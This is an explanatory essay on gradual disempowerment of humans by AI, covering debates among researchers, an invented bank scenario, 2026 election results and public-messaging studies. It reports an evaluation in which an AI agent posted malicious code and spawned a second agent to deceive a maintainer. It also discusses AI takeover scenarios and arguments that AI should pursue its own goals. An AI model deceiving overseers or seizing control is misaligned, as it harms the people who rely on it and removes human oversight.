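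Davidson then asked whether everyone could lose power even if developers had solved alignment. In this version, companies know how to make AI truthful but don't sell truthful AI, because it makes the companies look bad and customers prefer flattery. The companies don't want to admit this even internally, so their owners and employees have no truthful AI to consult. Governments want AI that justifies their competitive choices. A few people still insist on the truth and have AI invest for them, but they own less than 1% of the world's wealth and lose any vote about how to use the rest.

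In the version with misaligned AI, Davidson describes how coordination could fail because each country wants to verify the other's AI before allowing its own to be inspected. Before the two countries can rely on an agreement, the first country's AI has to inspect the second country's AI, including its training data. The second country refuses because the inspecting AI might pass its secrets to the first. It could agree if it had already verified the inspecting AI, but the first country won't allow that because it has the same worry about its own secrets.

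Davidson found these arguments more convincing than expected but still doesn't consider the risk large. Davidson argues that AI will have to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that this honesty may carry over to other subjects. A company could also keep a truthful model for its own use while selling one that flatters its users. Radical cultural change often happens because an older generation dies, which Davidson doesn't expect here. One reply was that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, as they stop working and fall out of touch, and that almost everyone could lose influence this way.

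### Whose AI is it?

Jan Kulveit's reply depends on what "aligned" means. If an aligned system does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, Kulveit thinks everyone could lose control to aligned AI. If an aligned system carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, Kulveit agrees that gradual disempowerment requires misalignment. But "solving alignment" in that sense also includes solving most of the political problem.

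Kulveit expects an institution's AI to serve the institution rather than the people who nominally run it. Even today, Kulveit argues, the head of a large organisation often serves it more than they control it. For example, Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. The king once had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the money. The authority still collects in the king's name, but he no longer decides what it collects or how the money is spent.

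Kulveit applies this to the American government. If its AI is aligned with the state, officials will end up rubber-stamping what it recommends. If its AI is aligned with the president personally, the republic will become a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI aligned with the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people.

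Duvenaud, too, gave Wiblin the example of kings declining into figureheads. A commenter on Davidson's notes objects that this was hardly gradual or peaceful. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II lost his throne, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British monarchs gave up their remaining powers knowing what could happen if they refused. This history looks more like a few violent takeovers followed by peaceful surrenders, which weakens the monarchy as an example of gradual loss. It doesn't affect Kulveit's other point, that an organisation can keep acting in someone's name long after that person has stopped directing it.

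### When every AI obeys its user

Zvi Mowshowitz divides the problem into two phases in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. In Phase 1, people have to align AI with its users and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they succeed, Phase 2 begins, and they have to keep control of the future while AI gets further ahead of them at almost everything. Mowshowitz expects them to fail by default, even if each person has a superintelligent AI that obeys only that person. This failure doesn't require any AI to disobey, misunderstand its instructions, revolt or conspire with other AI systems.

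Mowshowitz argues that people get more done by giving an AI a goal and letting it act freely than by supervising it, so people who insist on supervising lose to those who don't. More and more systems therefore act on their own, often with a simple goal such as making as much money as possible, until people no longer make the important decisions. Mowshowitz criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for assuming that people will control AI systems because they own them. Mowshowitz thinks many systems will become fully autonomous because people choose to make them so.

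This is a better explanation of why owners would stop supervising their AI systems than of why they would stop benefiting from them. As Davidson points out, an owner can leave a system unsupervised and still keep the profit. If unowned systems grew faster by reinvesting everything, the owner's system could do the same. But after 30 years of this, the owner might have no way to collect the money.

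A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thinks corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off, would solve the problem. Corrigibility would help the owner get the money back, but it would not help with competition if the owner lost business with every correction.

### A bank with contented shareholders

The hypothetical bank is a hard case for both sides if its shareholders are content, dividends rise every year, and the AI system follows every instruction. The loan officers and rejected applicants have lost control, but it is less clear whether the shareholders have.

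People can be happy about things they don't control, such as good weather, so their contentment doesn't show that they are in control. That depends on what would happen if they wanted something else. Suppose they vote to lend more to households with short credit histories, although this will reduce profits.

If the system carries out the order and an independent test confirms it, the shareholders are in control. Davidson's description then fits well, because the officers and borrowers have lost power while the shareholders have kept theirs. Borrowers would need rights they could enforce against the shareholders.

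If the system carries out the order but nobody can confirm that it did, the shareholders get what they want only because the system happens to be loyal. A disloyal system would have sent them the same reassuring reports. They can still set goals, but in practice they can no longer challenge or reverse decisions. No misaligned AI has taken this ability from them, and better ways of checking the system could restore it.

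The system may also carry out the order openly, but the bank then loses so much business to its rivals that the shareholders cancel the policy within a year. They can still give any order, but they can afford only one. Nobody else has gained the power they lost, since the AI is obedient and the rival banks' shareholders are in the same position. This outcome fits neither half of Davidson's dilemma. However, it lasts only while the owners can't agree on a common policy, and Davidson expects small groups to be able to agree.

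### Slow and sudden loss together

David Krueger places gradual disempowerment on a two-dimensional spectrum with scenarios in which AI suddenly seizes power. The two extremes differ both in speed and in whether people hand over power willingly, and the bank could lose control in any of these ways:

| | People hand over control | The AI system takes control |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | The bank lets the system decide a little more each year | The system gives advice that makes the bank depend on it more each year |
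| Suddenly | During a crisis, the government orders every bank to automate lending within a month | The system locks out the bank's engineers overnight |

Many cases fall between these, because people also give up control through recklessness or negligence. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports one from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. People had given an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude a challenge to complete, and while attempting it the agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. The agent then chose to deceive the project's human maintainer by creating a second agent, which posed as a user and tried to convince the maintainer that the code was reasonable.

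Krueger considers gradual disempowerment entirely compatible with a sudden takeover. In one of the outcomes Krueger thinks most likely, competition makes people delegate more to AI and race recklessly towards superintelligence. They ignore the warning signs, and eventually a rogue AI emerges.

Delegation could also make a takeover attempt more likely to succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that an AI system will try to seize power. If people can still run the banks, power grids and armies without AI, the attempt might succeed one time in five, so the risk of takeover is 1%. If they can't, the attempt might succeed four times in five, and the risk rises to 4% even though the AI is no more misaligned. Limiting delegation could therefore be worthwhile even for someone who worries only about takeover.

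The difference in speed may also be smaller than the names suggest. Mowshowitz expects the "gradual" process to take a small number of years, and quotes a summary by Benjamin Todd that estimates perhaps five to ten.

Paul Christiano, who wrote the 2019 story of slow failure, now gives an even shorter timeline for a takeover. In November 2026 he began a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called it "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. These estimates are an expert's judgements and don't come from a model or dataset.

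Despite the warning, Christiano may not have changed his explanation of how people would lose control. He defines a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and nobody, not even the American president, could stop them. This definition doesn't depend on speed, so the influence-seeking systems in the 2019 story would also end up taking over. But three years would leave little time for the slower processes, such as a government's tax revenue shifting from wages to AI or a generation of loan officers retiring.

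Christiano also expects a takeover to be hard to recognise. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano thinks an AI system could play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether the problem was the AI, the government or a technology company. They could mistake an AI takeover for a human power grab, or the reverse.

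### Whether handing over control would be bad

Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to well-aligned AI, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Davidson compares insisting on human control to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. AI that shared people's goals could also achieve more of them, and in that sense would increase people's effective control.

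This is a strong argument if control means getting the results people want. A family refused a loan by a prejudiced officer would be better served by a fair AI system. But human control also includes the ability to challenge and reverse decisions, which matters most if people turn out to be wrong about the AI. Davidson's case for handing over decisions depends on having strong evidence that the AI is deeply aligned, and the disagreement is partly about whether people will wait for that evidence.

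Matthew Barnett, commenting on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that the outcome could be good even if AI systems have goals of their own. The Industrial Revolution reduced the influence of aristocrats, but few people now regret this. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, and most other people lived better. Barnett thinks humans and AI systems could likewise both gain from trade. AI systems may also be moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. If so, he says, people should let them develop and pursue their own goals peacefully and lawfully, as parents do with their children. He thinks a flourishing AI civilisation might be worth working for even if humans had relatively little power in it.

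Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what people could offer in trade if AI did nearly everything better. Barnett answered that they could live off land, businesses and investments, as many retired people do, and that laws would protect them just as laws now protect individuals from the far greater power of everyone else. Turner doubted that laws could bind superintelligent AI, arguing that chimpanzees could never have made laws to keep humans out of their habitat. Turner also expected AI to earn higher returns on capital than people and eventually own all capital.

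Both could be partly right, because people can get richer while their share of wealth shrinks, just as careful firms can grow while losing market share. If people earned 5% a year on 99% of all wealth, AI systems earned 8% on the rest, and both reinvested all their earnings, AI systems would own half after about 163 years, but people would be more than 2,800 times richer. Their loss would stay relative only if the law still protected their property and they could still afford scarce things such as land.

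Barnett had earlier criticised *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* for a definition of disempowerment that blurs relative and absolute loss.

Mowshowitz accepts that a deliberate transfer of power to AI need not end in disaster, but has yet to see a plan for one with much chance of avoiding human extinction. He thinks people's chances are especially poor if they lose control unintentionally.

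Krueger describes the same process as the replacement of humanity. In public talks, Krueger often points out that many AI companies and researchers aim more or less openly to automate all human labour. Krueger also says that many people in the field see humanity as a "bootloader" for AI, Elon Musk's term. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) In Krueger's scenario, as AI takes over people's jobs, the people who still have power are increasingly those who want to merge with machines. They become cyborgs, their human parts gradually disappear, and eventually no humans are left.

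Krueger doesn't show that losing influence would lead to humans being replaced by cyborgs, which is a much bigger claim. Barnett and Krueger also judge the change by different standards. Barnett counts the interests of any sentient being, so a world run by happy AI systems could be a success. Someone who thinks humanity's survival matters for its own sake would see the same world as a terrible loss. Evidence about wages or loan decisions can't settle that disagreement.

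The researcher Wei Dai agrees with much of Krueger's description of a dysfunctional world but prefers to call many of its troubles "human safety problems". Dai uses Krueger's example of a button that pays a million dollars and has a 1% chance of destroying the world. Dai argues that if AI systems were pressing such buttons, people would call it a safety problem and try to take away the systems' power. Describing the problem as disempowerment when humans press them suggests that humans should be kept in power.

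Dai would rather find out why people act unsafely and make them safer. Dai prefers a long pause in AI development, during which people would work out how to make philosophical progress reliably and improve morally and socially. Dai calls this a long shot, but doubts that spreading power more evenly would be enough, because even someone who owned a small part of the solar system could have absolute power over the digital minds they created there.

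At the bank, Dai's approach would start with the directors who dropped human review to save money, even though they knew the risk to everyone else. Giving those directors back control of lending would leave them to make that choice again.

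## Whether people would notice and resist

The bank's directors could drop human review because nobody stopped them. Loan officers did not strike, rejected applicants did not picket the branches, and voters did not elect anyone who promised to bring the officers back. Accounts of gradual disempowerment depend on a similar lack of resistance across whole societies, lasting years or decades.

### What the scenarios leave out

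Petr Jedlička thinks such passivity is unlikely. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička examines the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh, whose scenario of accumulating harms ends in collapse. Both accounts describe only positive feedback, which reinforces a change. For example, companies that profit from AI spend some of the profit on lobbying for looser rules, which bring more profit. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. If the bank's refusals made applicants angry enough to elect a stricter regulator, each refusal would make a limit on refusals more likely.

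How much opposition limits AI's role depends on how strong it is. Suppose AI decides a share *D* of all loans, competition adds 0.1*D* to that share each year, and opposition subtracts 0.2*D*². When the share is 10%, competition adds 1 percentage point a year and opposition removes 0.2. At 50%, each is worth 5 points, so the share stops growing. If opposition were half as strong, the share would keep growing toward 100%. Jedlička does not estimate the strength of either force.

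Jedlička traces the omission to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. In a weaker version, society influences technology too, but technical progress is still the main driver. Jedlička prefers an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

This criticism is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who blame incentives more than machines and think that people can still intervene. Competition can also push people to adopt AI when they are free to refuse it, if those who refuse lose customers to those who adopt it. But Jedlička is right that there is little in either scenario about people organising against what is happening to them.

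Jedlička imagines two hostile camps: "AI-loyalists", who would depend on the AI industry for their living, and "anti-AI radicals", who would have lost jobs or autonomy to it. Ideas can help create such camps. Marx predicted a conflict between workers and capitalists, and movements inspired by him tried to bring it about. Beliefs about who is to blame can also matter more than the facts. If a bank dismissed its officers because of a bad investment but the public blamed AI, people would turn against AI.

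Countries would also respond differently. Jedlička thinks the European Union's social security and workers' rights may help it absorb job losses, and that the Chinese Communist Party can control both how companies deploy AI and what people hear about it. The United States leaves much more to companies. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that cautious countries will fall behind and come under pressure to copy less cautious ones, so these differences protect people only where a country can stay cautious despite that pressure.

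Finally, reactance theory gives a psychological reason to expect resistance. The theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, holds that people who feel they are losing a freedom become motivated to get it back. A loan applicant who never cared who decided their application might start to care on learning that no human can reconsider the decision. Jedlička accepts that people may grow attached to AI instead. In a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues, children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and the robots gave them a sense of security while they were separated from their mothers.

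### Disruption caused by expecting advanced AI

The "technological singularity" is a hypothetical point at which AI improves so fast that it transforms the world. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in how society works, caused by people expecting that point to arrive. The social singularity could come before the technological one, and it could change what happens to AI.

The idea builds on what the sociologist Robert Merton called a self-fulfilling prophecy. If customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A prediction of the technological singularity might have the opposite effect, alarming people so much that they prevent it. Protests and delays count as a social singularity only if they are powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI.

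This makes the idea hard to test, since nobody can be sure that a movement has become powerful enough until it has succeeded. Expectations can also speed up AI development, because a government that expects a rival to build powerful AI may hurry to build it first. Jedlička allows for both acceleration and restraint, so the idea doesn't imply that people will delegate less to AI.

### Workers who fought machines

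Jedlička's historical evidence includes two English revolts. In 1811 and 1812, textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines that threatened their livelihoods. In the Swing Riots, which began in 1830, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines that were taking away their main winter work. Jedlička says the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived.

The Luddites won some wage rises, but they did not stop textile machinery from spreading. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent in thousands of soldiers, and a court in York had 17 men hanged in January 1813.

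The farm labourers did better, although the courts had 19 of them executed and sent nearly 500 to Australia. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians whose 1969 book Jedlička cites, considered them the most effective machine-breakers of the century because threshing machines did not return on the old scale. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck later found that the riots helped reformers in the 1831 election, which led to the Reform Act of 1832. The Act gave more people the vote, but not the labourers.

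These workers had some power because employers needed them, but much of their power came from the damage they could do. Farmers who owned threshing machines needed fewer labourers in winter, but they still feared for their barns. Strikes were less effective because Parliament had banned unions until 1824. The government needed soldiers, constables and jurors to stop the revolts, and such people can sympathise with rioters. A state with automated police would need them less.

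American screenwriters went on strike for almost five months in 2023 and won a contract under which studios can't require them to use AI. They had leverage because the studios had no comparable supply of new scripts. If AI had been able to write equally popular scripts, the strike would have cost the studios much less and the writers would have had less leverage, as the institutional account predicts.

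Jedlička expects today's threatened workers to organise better than earlier ones because many are highly skilled professionals. The history supports the claim that people resist, but in these cases they mostly delayed the machines or changed the terms on which they were introduced.

### Whether resistance would come in time

Kulveit and colleagues think people may lose the ability to resist before enough of them want to. For example, AI surveillance could let a government predict unrest and stop it before it puts any pressure on those in power.

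A model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows why stopping unrest early could be effective. Suppose that one person in a crowd of 100 will protest alone, a second will join once one person is protesting, a third once two are, and so on, until all 100 are protesting. If the police remove the first person beforehand, nobody protests, although the other 99 are as angry as before. The model also helps explain why revolts come as a surprise, since a small difference between two equally angry crowds can lead one to revolt and the other not to.

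Elections are harder to stop this way because nobody has to go first in a secret ballot. But AI could weaken them through persuasion and dependence. Companies could use their growing wealth to shape public opinion, and use AI to find out which messages work. People might not want to restrict systems that provide affection, advice and teaching they can't easily get elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people who avoid AI to be at a disadvantage, much like people who go to court without a lawyer. Even if voters elected a government that opposed delegating to AI, its ministers might rely on AI to learn what the law was and how to change it.

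People might also have less reason to rebel if life seems good. Kulveit and colleagues expect that if disempowerment is only relative, crime could fall and public services could improve.

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that because gradual disempowerment would be slow, people would have time to see what was going wrong and could then respond much more effectively than they could today. They could also use powerful AI to help, unless it was severely misaligned. By contrast, people may not recognise an AI takeover or a coup until it is too late, and whoever is behind it will fight back. Davidson therefore suggests leaving work on gradual disempowerment until later.

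Climate change is a reason to doubt this. Jedlička mentions it as a harm that became clear only after fossil fuels were entrenched. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, but global emissions kept rising for decades, even though scientists understood the problem better every year. Davidson's argument works if people decide to respond while they still can. It fails in Davidson's own opposing scenario, where people gradually stop wanting to hear the truth.

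### Signs from 2026

Many Americans already want AI to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast. About eight in ten people wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, but 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

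Worry about AI does not necessarily stop people from delegating to it. In the same poll, 10% said they had used AI to decide whom to vote for, or planned to.

In the midterm elections on 3 November, local ballots in ten states included 41 measures about data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Opponents of development won 40 of them, losing only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists nine Ohio communities that voted for bans, though four of the bans apply only to sites using more than 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin measure requires voters to approve any development costing more than $450 million.

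It is less clear how much AI mattered in the national elections, because pollsters got very different answers:

- The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI was the main influence on 1% of voters, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.
- In an October NBC poll, 3% called AI data centres the country's most important issue, as Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) recounts.
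- In NBC's exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*.

These results are compatible, because the first two count only people's top issue. Someone who fears that a data centre will raise their electricity bill may name the cost of living as their top issue and still call data centres a major factor. The exit polls described in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) fit this reading, since over half of voters called data centres a major factor but data centres were not the most important issue.

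Which candidates won is weaker evidence. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counts 13 supporters of faster AI adoption among 15 House Republicans who lost their seats. But Republicans were losing for many reasons, and most of those who kept their seats may have supported faster adoption too. Reason also notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. The evidence best fits the conclusion of Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

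The local votes are an example of the negative feedback that Jedlička says is missing from the scenarios. Yet most of the complaints were about electricity, water, noise and land rather than who makes decisions. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, links the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and to a years-long fight by Black environmental organisers. If a company paid residents' electricity bills and built quieter cooling systems, many of them might drop their opposition, and AI in the data centre could then make a bank's lending decisions without anyone objecting.

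Some people had a broader worry. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a webinar that voters felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control." Young union members in Michigan told him they feared for the careers they were just starting. Mamo suggested training and possibly rules on AI-related layoffs, but admitted the rules would be hard to enforce because it is difficult to tell when automation has caused a job loss.

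The effect on AI use is still uncertain. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that temporary bans might affect about 45% of planned growth in American data centre capacity. But Revell (2026) reports in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that analysts still expected strong spending on AI in 2027, and that President Trump could veto any federal law. Companies could also build data centres elsewhere. A shortage of computing power would make AI more expensive for everyone, but it would not particularly discourage the uses that leave people least able to object.

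### What makes a step hard to reverse

A choice can be hard to reverse, even if it was never the best one, because people have spent money on it, built routines and rules around it, and need to stay compatible with others who made it too. Social scientists call this lock-in. Jedlička's example is the British "gauge war", in which railway companies laid tracks of different widths until Parliament set a standard for new lines in 1846. The Great Western Railway had already built many miles of wider track and did not finish replacing it until 1892.

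The invented bank could have reversed the fourth year's new default the next morning and gone back to requiring an officer's approval, because the officers were still there and knew how to judge a loan.

Returning decisions to people gets harder once the bank stops hiring and, as in the earlier example, its staff of 200 officers shrinks by a fifth each year. If the bank needs 50 officers to decide every application by hand, it has enough for about six years. If voters take eight years to demand human decisions and the legislature takes another three to pass a law, 17 officers are left. Each can train two newcomers every three years, so the bank would have 51 officers three years after the law passed.

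Other obstacles could be worse. Investors might refuse to buy mortgages without the system's risk scores, and house sellers might expect buyers to get a loan within minutes. The government might be using taxes on automated banks to fund a state income, so ordering the banks to slow down would cut the money its voters live on. The government could remove each obstacle separately, but it would have to remove all of them for the law to work.

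A regulator could measure how hard it is for the bank to work without its system by making it switch the system off for one week a year and decide loans by hand. In the seventh year after the bank stopped hiring, it would have 42 officers and would fall behind. Voters would learn of the problem a year before they would otherwise have demanded a law, while those officers could still train others.

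## How the public responds to different accounts of the risk

When voters learn that a bank can't manage a week without its AI system, whether they demand a law may depend on the explanation they hear: that the bank no longer needs people like them, that careful banks are losing business to fast ones, that no bank can afford to keep human review unless the others do too, or that hardly anyone can still judge a loan. Researchers have tested many messages about AI on the public, but there seems to be no published experiment comparing these four explanations.

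### Four kinds of response

People who hear a warning about AI can respond in at least four ways. They may:

1. believe that the outcome is more likely than they thought,
2. find the argument compelling,
3. rank the problem as more important than others, or
4. act, for example by signing a petition, giving money or changing their vote.

One reader of an article about the bank might think there is a 70% chance that people will lose control of lending, but care more about the rent. Another might put the chance at 5% and still want a law now, because the loss would be hard to reverse. A third might find the article compelling but become no more worried, because they already believed all of it. All three might take no action.

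In real surveys too, people's belief in a risk can differ from the importance they give it. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample for their reasons and reported the results in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Among those who disagreed, 36% said other problems mattered more, often naming climate change. Another 23.4% said AI would not cause extinction, and 21.6% said it was not a threat yet.

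Some of these people might still worry about a slower loss of control. One thought the extinction risk was overblown but saw much more danger in governments using AI on their own people. Another wrote that "AI will always rely on humans." Someone who believes this may never have considered whether banks and governments will always rely on humans, the question raised in the institutional account.

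### Eleven arguments, one of them about music

The closest thing to a comparison of accounts is a set of four informal polls that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2024. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports the results for about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and made the estimate again. One of the eleven was a control, which argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

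Before reading anything, participants gave an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. In the main poll, 20% of them then raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it alone. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand:

- People who gain much more power may choose a future that others would consider catastrophic.
- AI may speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and make them easier to get.
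- Events may move too fast for people to make real choices.

Arguments about dangerous new agents, such as AI as a more capable "second species", did less well. Three arguments ranked near the bottom: that AI systems are powerful black boxes, that anything with large impacts carries large risks, and that competition can produce results nobody wants. The argument from expert opinion did worst.

Two of the eleven arguments bear on gradual loss of control. As published by AI Impacts, the argument about competition, called "multi-agent dynamics", combines the selection and coordination accounts. It covers both selection pressure and situations in which well-meaning parties' best strategies endanger everyone. It is only two sentences long and does not describe what people would lose, so its poor result may be weak evidence of how a fuller version of either account would do.

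The other argument, "loss of control via inferiority", is that AI will become much better than people at making decisions, people will hand most decisions over to it, and they will then lose control of the future. This is close to what happens at the invented bank. The argument ranked in the middle group, below the three arguments about human processes. No argument in the polls concerned institutions that stop needing people, or people who lose their skills.

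A repeat of the poll might also rank the arguments in a different order. If AI Impacts divided the 500 people evenly, about 45 read each argument, and a typical argument raised the estimates of nine of them. With a group that small, a true rate of 20% could easily appear as anything from 8% to 32%.

The music text ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates of the risk but third from the top for being compelling, though all eleven texts averaged between 2 and 3 on the compellingness scale. AI Impacts took this result as evidence against the hope that the public can tell a real argument for AI risk from noise. Readers may instead have been convinced only that AI will produce a lot of music, since they weren't asked what else the text was meant to convince them of. Either way, a high rating for "compelling" doesn't show that anyone has become more worried, and one participant rated an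 argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

### What counterarguments did

In the first of the four polls, participants saw a few counterarguments listed under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. If the 28 who changed their estimate had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 80 tries. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments, and in later polls estimates rose overall.

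AI Impacts compared separate polls rather than randomly assigned groups within one poll, so the polls may have differed in other ways too. But the reversal is large, and it matters for accounts of gradual loss because people will rarely hear them unopposed. For example, the counterargument to the inferiority argument was that people don't generally become disempowered by owning software far better than they are. It is short and fits everyone's experience. One commenter suggested printing a reply under each counterargument, which might restore the original effect or just reverse the direction again.

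The way participants entered their answers also affected the results. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People who chose between buttons gave much lower initial estimates, possibly because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal. A similar effect might explain why citing expert opinion failed. The commenter pointed out that the text mentioned experts who put the risk at around 5%, which could lower the estimates of anyone who had started higher.

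### Jobs and children before extinction

A larger study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Pollsters like this method because people can't rate everything highly.

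Messages about jobs were the most compelling, followed by those about children, all three of which did about equally well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest overall. The theme of a message mattered more than its style, although one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality did badly enough to lower the score of the whole mental health theme.

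Groups differed somewhat. People over 65 responded most to messages about children and jobs, those aged 25 to 34 responded strongly to inequality, and Trump voters were among those most receptive to messages about weapons. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

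Forced choices show only how messages compare with one another, so one theme would finish last even if everyone found all 18 messages alarming. The test also measured whether people find a message compelling, although Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Their focus groups suggest that people can find a message compelling without acting on it. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job to political action, often because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

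The four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and openly want to mobilise the public behind stronger AI rules. Before presenting the test, they argue for messages about everyday harms, and they say the test validates that view. None of this makes the ranking wrong, but an independent group should repeat the test, preferably with messages written by advocates of each theme.

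None of the six themes is about gradual loss of control. Messages about jobs come closest, since the institutional account begins with lost wages. But someone who fears for their own job doesn't necessarily believe that governments will stop serving citizens they don't need.

The phrase "loss of control" may also mean something different to the public. Trippenbach and colleagues used focus groups and an earlier survey of about 10,000 people in five countries to describe the people most likely to take political action over AI. One such group, whose members mostly have mid-level office jobs, saw AI as part of a wider loss of control, but they were describing power concentration when they talked about exploitation and "tech bros" who see only money.

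Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers far from their own experience. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of these effects for AI. If the effects do apply, describing the risk as a gradual loss of control would avoid the first problem but not the other two. Underestimating exponential growth would probably weaken the selection account most, since a growth advantage can look trivial for the first ten years.

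A danger may not have to feel personal to worry people. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. reports that 55% of participants in a study were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society. Clearer Thinking, the website that ran the study, tested 16 common worries collected from around the internet. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. Authoritarian control, which ranked above job losses, is at least related to gradual disempowerment.

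Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over everyday harms will produce general rules, such as audits, safety tests and liability for damage, but they accept that it might lead only to narrow measures. A law requiring outside audits of automated decisions might affect the invented bank's lending, but one that kept children away from companion chatbots wouldn't.

### Whether extinction stories distract people

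Some critics fear that dramatic stories about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Such stories might also draw attention away from a slow loss of control. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' concern in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

Hoes and Gilardi showed participants five news headlines with opening lines about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the content would differ. They then asked participants whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

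In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline after correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it.

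People considered immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses much more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of both about the same if they happened. This suggests the main reason extinction wasn't a leading worry was that people thought it was unlikely.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about one danger doesn't make people dismiss another a few minutes later. They don't test distraction over months. Because a reader can give two dangers equally high ratings, they also don't test distraction where attention is limited, as in a parliament that may have time for only one bill. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to sign a petition, which would have come closer to the fourth outcome, but the article's main text reports only the ratings.

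### A talk at Harvard and a change of wording

An hour of discussion can change people's minds more than five headlines. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterwards.

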